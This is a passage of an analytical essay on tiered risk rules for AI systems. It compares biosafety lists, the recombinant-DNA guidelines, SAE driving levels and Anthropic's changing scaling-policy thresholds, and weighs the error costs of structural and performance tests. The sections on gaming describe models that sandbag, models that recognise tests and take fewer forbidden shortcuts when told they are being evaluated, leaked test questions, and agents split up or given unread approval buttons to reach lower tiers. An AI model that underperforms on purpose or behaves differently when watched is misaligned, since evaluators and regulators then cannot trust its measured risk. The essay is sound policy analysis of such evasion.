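| Organism | NIH | EU | China (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
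| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Yellow fever virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Kyasanur Forest disease virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dengue virus | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These are some of the clearest disagreements, but Tian and Zheng found that the lists mostly agree. By a rough count from their tables, NIH and the EU put eight of the more than 40 organisms they both classify, nearly a fifth, in different groups. They also differ on particular strains of a few others. The EU chose the higher group for six of the eight. The tables focus on possible biological weapons, so the share might differ for pathogens in general.

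Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Under WHO's old criteria, a group 3 organism did not ordinarily spread from person to person, while the EU's group 3 includes organisms that may spread through the community. China's highest group also includes organisms that have never been found in China, a criterion that has more to do with geography than with the organism. A disease can be more dangerous in a country that has no vaccine for it, so two lists can differ without either being wrong. But it's hard to see how that could explain why anthrax is in a lower group in the United States than in Europe.

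An agent's classification also depends on the purpose of the list. Anthrax is in the top class on American, European and Russian lists of possible weapons, while HIV is in group 3 for laboratory safety and has no comparable place on those lists. US officials have also changed their minds about how many agents to include. According to *Trimming tiers*, the select agent list grew from 46 entries in 1996 to 79 in 2008. A 2010 presidential order then called for a shorter list, and officials eventually cut it to 66, which suggests they came to see some entries as false alarms.

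AI assessors would face similar choices. Two regulators could agree that an agent stores its user's messages for a week but disagree about whether that counts as long-term memory, or whether long-term memory should put a system in the top tier.

### How often did reviewers flag dual-use research?

Broad judgement about consequences has tended to produce very few flags. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from funders and journals that had agreed to look for dual-use risks:

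| Reviewer | Period | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | To the end of 2006 | 3 proposals |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | 2 proposals |
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After 2003 | 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 28 of 74,000 biology submissions |

Nature's rate is about one in 2,600, and its editors rejected none of the 28 papers on security grounds. The Wellcome Trust turned down its two later proposals because of their scientific quality.

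Reviewers who flag this little can't be raising many false alarms, but we can't tell from the counts how much they missed. Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable because the US government had greatly increased its spending on biodefence, which funds the kind of work that might cause concern. The numbers may be low because dangerous research is rare, or because reviewers judged one experiment at a time without an agreed way to weigh its risks and many scientists did not realise that others could misuse their work.

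Checking for misses would take a lot of work. Suppose Nature's reviewers missed as many worrying papers as they found, leaving another 28 among the rest. A second team that carefully reread 1,000 unflagged papers would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of them. An AI regulator trying to estimate how many dangerous systems are in its lowest tier will have the same problem if such systems are rare.

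In one disputed case, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have wrongly exempted research from extra review. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to modify coronaviruses. NIH decided that the work did not need the extra review for enhanced pathogens because it did not expect the viruses to become more transmissible or more harmful in people. Some of the modified viruses then proved more harmful than the original in animals altered to resemble humans, though this doesn't prove that they were more dangerous to people. DARPA, the US military's research agency, rejected a proposal from the same organisation for similar work, but it may have done so for reasons other than risk.

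### A worked example with 1,000 systems

Nobody has measured the error rates of either method, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. A structural rule that catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones would miss 2 dangerous systems and wrongly flag 294 harmless ones. A performance rule that catches 60% and wrongly flags 5% would miss 8 and wrongly flag 49. These rates fit the general pattern that structural rules tend to flag widely and performance tests tend to miss risks from deployment.

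The table adds two extreme rules for comparison, one that flags nothing and one that flags everything.

| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Performance | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Structural | 18 | 2 | 294 |
| Flag everything | 20 | 0 | 980 |

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a rule that flags nothing classifies 98% of the systems correctly, compared with 94% for the performance rule and 70% for the structural rule.

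A better comparison puts a cost on each kind of error. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the structural rule costs 2*M* + 294*F* and the performance rule costs 8*M* + 49*F*. The structural rule avoids six misses at the price of 245 extra false alarms, so it is better only if

*M* > (245/6) × *F* ≈ 41*F*.

If a false alarm leads to $20,000 of unnecessary testing, the structural rule is worth using when a miss costs more than about $820,000. The loss from a leaked customer list might not reach that figure, but the loss from an epidemic certainly would. If a false alarm keeps a useful product off the market, its cost, *F*, is much larger, and so is the break-even point.

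Flagging nothing does the least harm if a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm, and flagging everything does the least harm if a miss is more than 343 times as bad. With these rates, a regulator that thinks a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm shouldn't use either method to let systems into a lower tier.

The result also depends on how many systems are dangerous. In general,

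break-even = (difference in false-alarm rates / difference in catch rates) × (harmless systems / dangerous systems).

With 20 dangerous systems, this is (0.25/0.30) × (980/20) ≈ 41. With 100 it falls to 7.5, and with two it rises to about 416. Two regulators could therefore accept the same error rates and costs but choose different rules because they disagree about how common dangerous systems are.

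The calculation treats all misses as equally bad, which favours the structural rule if the systems it misses are the most dangerous ones. Suppose that two of the 20 dangerous systems are chat assistants with expert knowledge of pathogens, and that missing either one is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, while missing any of the other 18 is as bad as 50. If the structural rule misses those two assistants, its errors are equivalent to 2 × 1,000 + 294 = 2,294 false alarms. If the performance rule catches both and misses eight of the others, its errors are equivalent to 8 × 50 + 49 = 449. The structural rule's errors are then about five times as bad. Treating all misses as equal would still favour the structural rule, because missing a dangerous system is on average as bad as 145 false alarms, well above the break-even point of 41.

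## How can each method be gamed?

The error rates in the example of 1,000 systems were fixed, but real ones would change once companies responded to the rule. A company that wants to avoid the duties of a high tier can make its system safer, or it can change the features that the rule measures without reducing the danger.

### A test for gaming

Removing a feature to reach a lower tier is compliance if the risk falls too, and gaming if it doesn't. If the owner of the always-on agent deletes its long-term memory, a malicious instruction can no longer sit in a saved note for weeks, so the agent is safer. If the owner instead moves the notes into a shared folder that the agent reads every morning, an assessor might tick "no memory", but the same attack would still work.

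This test depends on effects rather than motives, which a regulator can rarely prove. An assessor could apply it by testing the old and new versions in the same dangerous situations, such as reading a web page with a hidden instruction, and comparing the damage.

Small improvements are harder to judge. If a redesign cuts a system's expected harm by 5% and moves it from the top tier to the bottom one, nobody has strictly gamed the rule, because the risk did fall. But the system now has the lightest safeguards and 95% of its old risk. An assessor should also ask whether the remaining risk fits the new tier.

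A rule is most vulnerable to gaming when the feature it measures is easy to change and only loosely tied to harm, as a product's name is. Training computation is also loosely tied to harm, but a company that cuts it will usually get a weaker model, which discourages gaming. An agent's credentials are easy to remove, but they are so closely tied to harm that a regulator should be glad when a company removes them to get a lower tier.

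### Leaked test questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a public test can end up in the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and advised other developers to do the same.

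OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes.

Leaked questions usually raise a score, and a higher score on a test of dangerous ability means a stricter tier. A leak therefore doesn't directly help a company trying to avoid safeguards. But once people know that a test has leaked, a company with an unwelcome result can blame the leak. OpenAI faced this doubt about Astra and built a second test from newer flaws. This is a good answer, but it takes work every time. Leaks are more useful for gaming tests of safe behaviour, where a high score counts in the model's favour. A developer could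 train a model to pass the leaked questions without making it any safer elsewhere.

Faulty questions can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mainly tests that rejected correct repairs or checked for things not mentioned in the problem. A model that failed those problems, about 82 in total, and solved the rest of the 500 would score about 84%, so a tier starting at 85% would have been very hard to reach without having seen the answers. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

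### Weak effort and deliberate underperformance

A company that wants a low score can test its model badly. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. Its success rate is 5% if the testers allow one attempt, and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if they allow ten independent attempts and count any success as a pass. Both are honest measurements, but only the second is above a threshold of 20%.

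Weak testing can also be an oversight, which makes deliberate cases hard to identify. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, apparently by oversight. One check is to compare a company's safety tests with the benchmarks it uses to advertise the same model. If the advertised score is the best of several attempts with custom software, and the safety score comes from a single attempt without it, the company should have to explain the difference.

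A model can also sandbag, which means deliberately giving worse answers than it could, even though the testers may be doing their best. It does this either because someone trained it to or because the tendency emerged in training without anyone intending it. Only the first is gaming by the developer, but the tier is too low in both cases. Most low scores come from models that can't do the task, so a low score alone gives an assessor little reason to suspect sandbagging.

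### Models that suspect a test

Performance tiers also assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Cohen and colleagues argue that some future agents can't be safely tested because this assumption would fail. Current models already suspect very often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute described its recent pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

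A model can consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway, so 96% of the results weren't necessarily wrong. The 43% figure from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 is narrower because it covers only transcripts in which the suspicion affected a choice.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

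Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A tier rule based on these tests would produce false alarms rather than miss risky models.

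The blogger peralice found the more worrying pattern in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The experiment gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If a risk tier began at a 20% shortcut rate, the sentence would have moved Fable 5.2 below the threshold. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the wording because it had seemed the most telling in an earlier experiment. The sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the mere fact of one.

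### Relabelling and splitting an agent

Structural tiers avoid most of these problems, because a model can't change whether it has an approval step by underperforming on a test. But a developer has even more control over a system's design than over its test scores.

The easiest way to game a classification is to rename the system. Developers often distinguish an agent, in which the model chooses each step, from a workflow, in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance. The difference matters for risk because people can check fixed steps before anything runs. But a company could describe the always-on agent as a workflow that checks for messages, lets the model decide what to do about them, and repeats. The model would still choose every action that matters. A rule based on who chooses the next action would still cover this system, unlike a rule that applied only to products called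 "agents". The AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, so a company gains little by avoiding the word.

Splitting one agent into several works best against rules that add up features, such as Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for banks. It combines impact (*I*), autonomy (*A*) and a tool score (*T*), and its top tier, Tier 1, starts at 28.5. Suppose an agent has an impact of 8, the maximum autonomy of 5 and four tools for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. Its developer could change it in three ways:

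| Design | *I* | *A* | *T* | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8 | 5 | 20 | 32.0 | 1 |
| Two linked agents with two of the tools each | 8 | 5 | 10 | 28.0 each | 2 |
| Original agent plus an approval button that nobody reads | 8 | 1 | 20 | 12.8 | 3 |
| Four read-only tools instead of the irreversible ones | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6.8 | 3 |

The two linked agents can do everything the original could, but neither is in the top tier. The bank might lower each one's impact rating too, since each can do less damage alone. The last two designs are both in the lowest tier, although one of them can still send the bank's money away.

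ARC's worst-score rule is harder to beat by splitting, because any agent that has a feature with the top rating stays in the high tier. A more general remedy is to score linked agents as one system, much as Osogami would count their actions together. Narayanan and Nagaraj already have banks record which agents use each other's output, so a bank could use those records to decide which agents to score together. Splitting isn't always gaming, though. If two agents share no data, accounts or instructions, an attacker who takes over one of them can do less damage than before the split.

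### Nominal approval and later additions

The approval button in the table works because the formula doesn't measure how carefully a person reviews each action before approving it. If an agent sends 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, its approver has about 14 seconds for each. A regulator could ask for records of how long approvers take and how often they refuse. It could also have someone occasionally insert a request that any careful reader would reject, and check whether the approver rejects it.

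A developer could also have an agent assessed without memory or tools and add them afterwards. This is gaming if the developer planned it from the start, and otherwise an ordinary change that calls for a new assessment. In either case, the certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would lapse only if the additions counted as a change to the agent's environment and somebody told the regulator. Users may add tools themselves, and some agents edit their own stored files, so an automatic record of a running system's permissions would be more reliable than a promise from its developer.

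### Tesla and the levels of driving automation

Carmakers already classify their own products by structure. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, by how the system and its user divide the work. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and supervise. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the user must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, it needs no human backup in those conditions.

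Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), driving automation levels are "assigned, rather than measured". They reflect the manufacturer's design intent, because SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests to verify a level. US federal guidance from 2016 also let manufacturers choose the level. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed.

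A vehicle's automation level affects what a company has to report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report when the automation disengages, but the reports leave out testing of any system below level 3, according to the DMV.

Official records confirm that Tesla told the department that City Streets, the part of its "Full Self-Driving" software that handles ordinary roads, was at level 2. In notes released by the California DMV (2021), an official wrote after a call on 9 March 2021 that Tesla's staff considered it "firmly in L2". At the time, 824 cars were in the pilot programme, 753 of them with Tesla employees. On 21 April, the department repeated the classification in a letter, along with Tesla's commitment to seek permits if it developed anything at level 3 or higher.

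Tesla had also told the department in December 2020 that the full release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, as quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a longer extract published by the news site The Deep Dive, Tesla said it expected no changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task.

Tesla's public statements were very different. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted level 5 by the end of 2021. When the DMV asked about this, a Tesla engineer replied that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality. From May 2021 Tesla advertised a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a ruling that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were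 misleading. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences.

Tesla's level was probably correct, and none of this shows that the company gamed it. Tesla told the DMV in November 2020 that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. In 2024 NHTSA still described the software as a "partial automation system", and the DMV's ruling against the advertising depended on the cars being unable to drive themselves. But a company can describe the same product as almost driverless to customers and as driver assistance to regulators, and only the second description determines its reporting duties. A driver who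 believes the advertising may stop paying attention to a car that needs constant supervision, and this could make the car more dangerous than one at a higher level.

SAE International anticipated that developers might claim a lower automation level for a car because a test driver supervises it. A car designed for level 4 therefore stays at level 4 during road tests. An AI rule could likewise classify an agent by the product its developer intends to sell, without lowering its tier for extra supervision during a trial.

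The standard has no such protection against nominal supervision. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the backup, and in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international version of the text, a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver. SAE International stresses that its levels impose no requirements and are not a judgement about safety. Defining roles this way makes sense for a vocabulary, but less sense once a regulator has attached duties to the levels.

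### A growth limit for altered viruses

Biological rules that measure a feature of an organism can have similar weaknesses. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and other organisations reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that screens sequences in DNA orders, until its developers improved it.

One dispute over a coronavirus grant concerned a performance threshold. NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, whose partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016, during the pause on gain-of-function funding, NIH let the work continue on the condition that if an altered virus grew more than ten times faster than the original, EcoHealth would stop the experiments with it and send NIH the data. EcoHealth had itself suggested a tenfold limit.

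The researchers later infected mice that carried a human receptor. In the first days, mice given some of the altered viruses had far more than ten times as much viral genetic material in their lungs as mice given the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had also become sicker, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away, even though its grant required it to.

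EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 progress report and that NIH had raised no objection. It also denied that the viruses had crossed the limit. The researchers had counted copies of viral genes, which can come from particles that are no longer infectious, and EcoHealth argued that this did not measure growth. The difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. But the condition applied to any "evidence" of faster growth, and a large early difference looks like evidence even if it is not proof.

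The next annual report was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. EcoHealth said NIH's online system had locked it out, but the US health department later found no evidence of this. A 2023 government audit faulted both organisations, in NIH's case for not promptly following up on the missing report. In January 2025, the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. NIH has said the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

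Nobody has shown that EcoHealth chose its measurement to stay under the limit. It didn't need to, because the condition didn't specify whether to count genes or infectious virus, or on which day to measure. A 20% threshold on an AI test leaves just as much room for argument unless it also specifies the number of attempts, the software around the model and who runs the test.

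## Why do tier boundaries move?

NIH and EcoHealth argued about whether a virus had crossed a limit, but the limit itself stayed at tenfold. Other tier boundaries move, in one of three ways:

- Someone rewrites the rule, by changing a threshold, a list of features or the safeguards that a tier requires.
- The measuring instrument wears out. The rule keeps its wording, but the test behind it no longer separates systems above the line from systems below it.
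- The population changes. The rule and the test stay the same, but a feature that was rare when someone wrote the rule becomes normal.

Lowering a tier because its systems did less harm than people feared is a justified revision, but lowering it because the safeguards cost too much is drift. The people who set a rule often have both reasons, as happened when the American rules for recombinant DNA were relaxed.

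### Recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could harm the people working with it. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume, and agreed to match containment to the estimated risk. In June 1976 NIH turned this idea into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

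The guidelines had two containment scales. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous work. The biological scale ranked host bacteria by how poorly they would survive if they escaped. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant that further tests had confirmed this.

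For "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copied random pieces of an organism's DNA, the required level depended on where the DNA came from. DNA from primates needed the strictest containment because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. This was close to a structural rule, since a scientist knows whether DNA came from a monkey without testing what it does. NIH relaxed it in stages:

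| Rules from | Random pieces of primate DNA in *E. coli* K-12 |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| January 1979 | P2 with EK2 |
| January 1980 | P1 with EK1 |
| July 1981 | Exempt, with some exceptions |

In five years the same experiment dropped from near the top of the scale to a level with almost no special requirements. Two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, then proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee rejected this in 1982, and experiments with genes for the most potent toxins still needed special approval.

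### Did evidence or pressure relax the rules?

There was evidence that the first rules had been too strict. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign DNA would not enable the bacterium E. coli K-12 to cause an epidemic. That year, researchers also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium was less likely to make a working animal protein by accident. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

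There was also political and commercial pressure. Congress was considering laws to regulate the research, many scientists were lobbying against them, and companies had begun to see how much money they could make by producing drugs such as insulin in bacteria. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that participants in the Falmouth workshop answered only a narrow question about epidemics, and that supporters of looser rules treated the answer as if it covered every hazard, including harm to a single laboratory worker. In his memoir *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director at the time, gives more weight to the growing evidence.

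The timing gives Wright some support, because Rowe and Martin published their results in March 1979, two months after the first large relaxation took effect. But decades of work with K-12 have since produced no known outbreak, so the 1976 tier was probably too strict for most of these experiments. Pressure may have determined when the rules changed, but the evidence was good enough to justify most of the change.

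NIH also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because K-12 was essentially the same bacterium in 1981 as in 1976 and evidence about it stayed relevant. Anthropic has supported a long laboratory trial of its models' usefulness in biology, but it says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic changed its tier rules several times before its February 2026 rewrite and recorded its reasons. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had decided that the level of ability it originally considered did not need them. This was a judgment about how dangerous the ability is, so the change counts as a justified revision if that judgment is correct.

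A change in May 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than by stealing a model, and that few employees could steal one. This argument is also about danger, but Anthropic eased the standard in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect and had to meet it.

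Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language. It kept the AI Safety Levels only as names for safeguards already in place, and called fixed lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". It also separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved protection against theft by the most capable states into the second group, which Anthropic does not promise to carry out alone.

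Anthropic now relies partly on two new documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are. The goals have led to some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters and finished almost three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

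Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", so reaching one did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

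These are reasons for not promising to act alone, and some are good ones. But none of them is that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought, and they don't show that a given ability needs weaker safeguards.

### Outside views of the rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how their view of the new policy changed from rather negative to more positive. They worried most that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

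Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old thresholds gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic loses less by admitting that a risk is high. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that nobody will follow, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They still worry that Anthropic largely reports on itself, and that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies may weaken their commitments without adding the new reports.

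*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It had not promised to do this, so a company can evidently be cautious without a fixed rule. But outsiders had no threshold from which to predict the pause, and they have none for judging when it should end.

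### A threshold that changed three times

The rewrite also changed what counts as a dangerous ability. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on the wording:

| Version | What crosses the line |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model can do the whole job of a junior, remote-only researcher. A second, higher line is two years of AI progress in one |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The lower line is gone |
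| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same idea, but "doubling" refers to progress in AI abilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles by a stricter definition, plausibly because of AI |

A model that could do a junior researcher's job without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed one of Anthropic's risk thresholds in January 2026 but not in March. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to explaining how it has reduced the misalignment risk from such a model, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same information.

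On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this lower line. The policy that removed the line took effect 14 days later. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for its stronger models whether or not they crossed the line, so its safeguards may not have weakened in practice. The change still fits the definition of boundary drift, because the boundary moved just as models were approaching it and Anthropic gave no evidence that the ability had become safer.

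The July change was narrower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose AI progress used to be a ninefold improvement a year. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. Now suppose computing power becomes scarce, so that progress without AI's help would fall to threefold a year, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate expected without its help, since 3 × 3 = 9, but progress is no faster than before and does not meet the threshold.

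Anthropic defends this by arguing that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace may continue. This is a plausible argument about danger. But such a company would depend heavily on AI to do its research, and progress could speed up very quickly if the shortage of computing power ended.

A rewrite can also make a threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 3.0's threshold for new kinds of biological or chemical weapon covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, the harm only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which made the rule stricter. But the model now had to replace the rare specialists whose expertise such a team would otherwise need, which is harder than giving significant help. Whether the new threshold covers more models depends on which of the two conditions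 they fail to meet.

### When tests wear out

Some of these changes followed from a problem with the tests. When strong models all score near the top of a test, it can no longer show that any of them lacks a dangerous ability. The written threshold stays the same, but the company no longer has evidence for keeping a model below it. If the company assumes a model has the ability because it can't rule it out, as Anthropic's old rule required, the model moves up a tier. If the company relies on judgement instead, the boundary moves with the opinions of the people judging.

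Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but fell short of the threshold for new weapons.

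For the next model, Mythos 5.2, part of the evidence came from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic never specified what result would have put it above. He calls such decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

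The same thing happened to tests of AI research. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on what the model could do without developing more hard tasks. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. Anthropic's own case that the risk was low also relied on comparing the model with the company's human researchers, and recent progress with the existing trend.

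These comparisons may be better evidence than a test that every new model passes, but they are much harder for an outsider to repeat. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR far more access later in the year, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster.

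### Crossing a line by forecast

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met the AI-research threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, it reported that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

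Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the line earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, METR worked out from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had probably passed the threshold already.

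A factor of 1.97 is too close to the threshold of 2 to show that the models are below it. If the true baseline rate were 5% lower than the estimate, the factor would be 1.97/0.95 ≈ 2.07, and the models would be above the threshold. Nobody can measure the baseline that precisely, because it is how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

Data on past progress arrive after the research that caused it, so a company that waited for proof instead of using forecasts could be late with its safeguards. But Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects, so readers can't check the forecast. It is also unclear how much meeting the threshold changes in practice. It calls for ambitious security research, full logs of AI development and, in some cases, outside review of the Risk Report, but Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications"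 when it announced the result.

### When memory becomes normal

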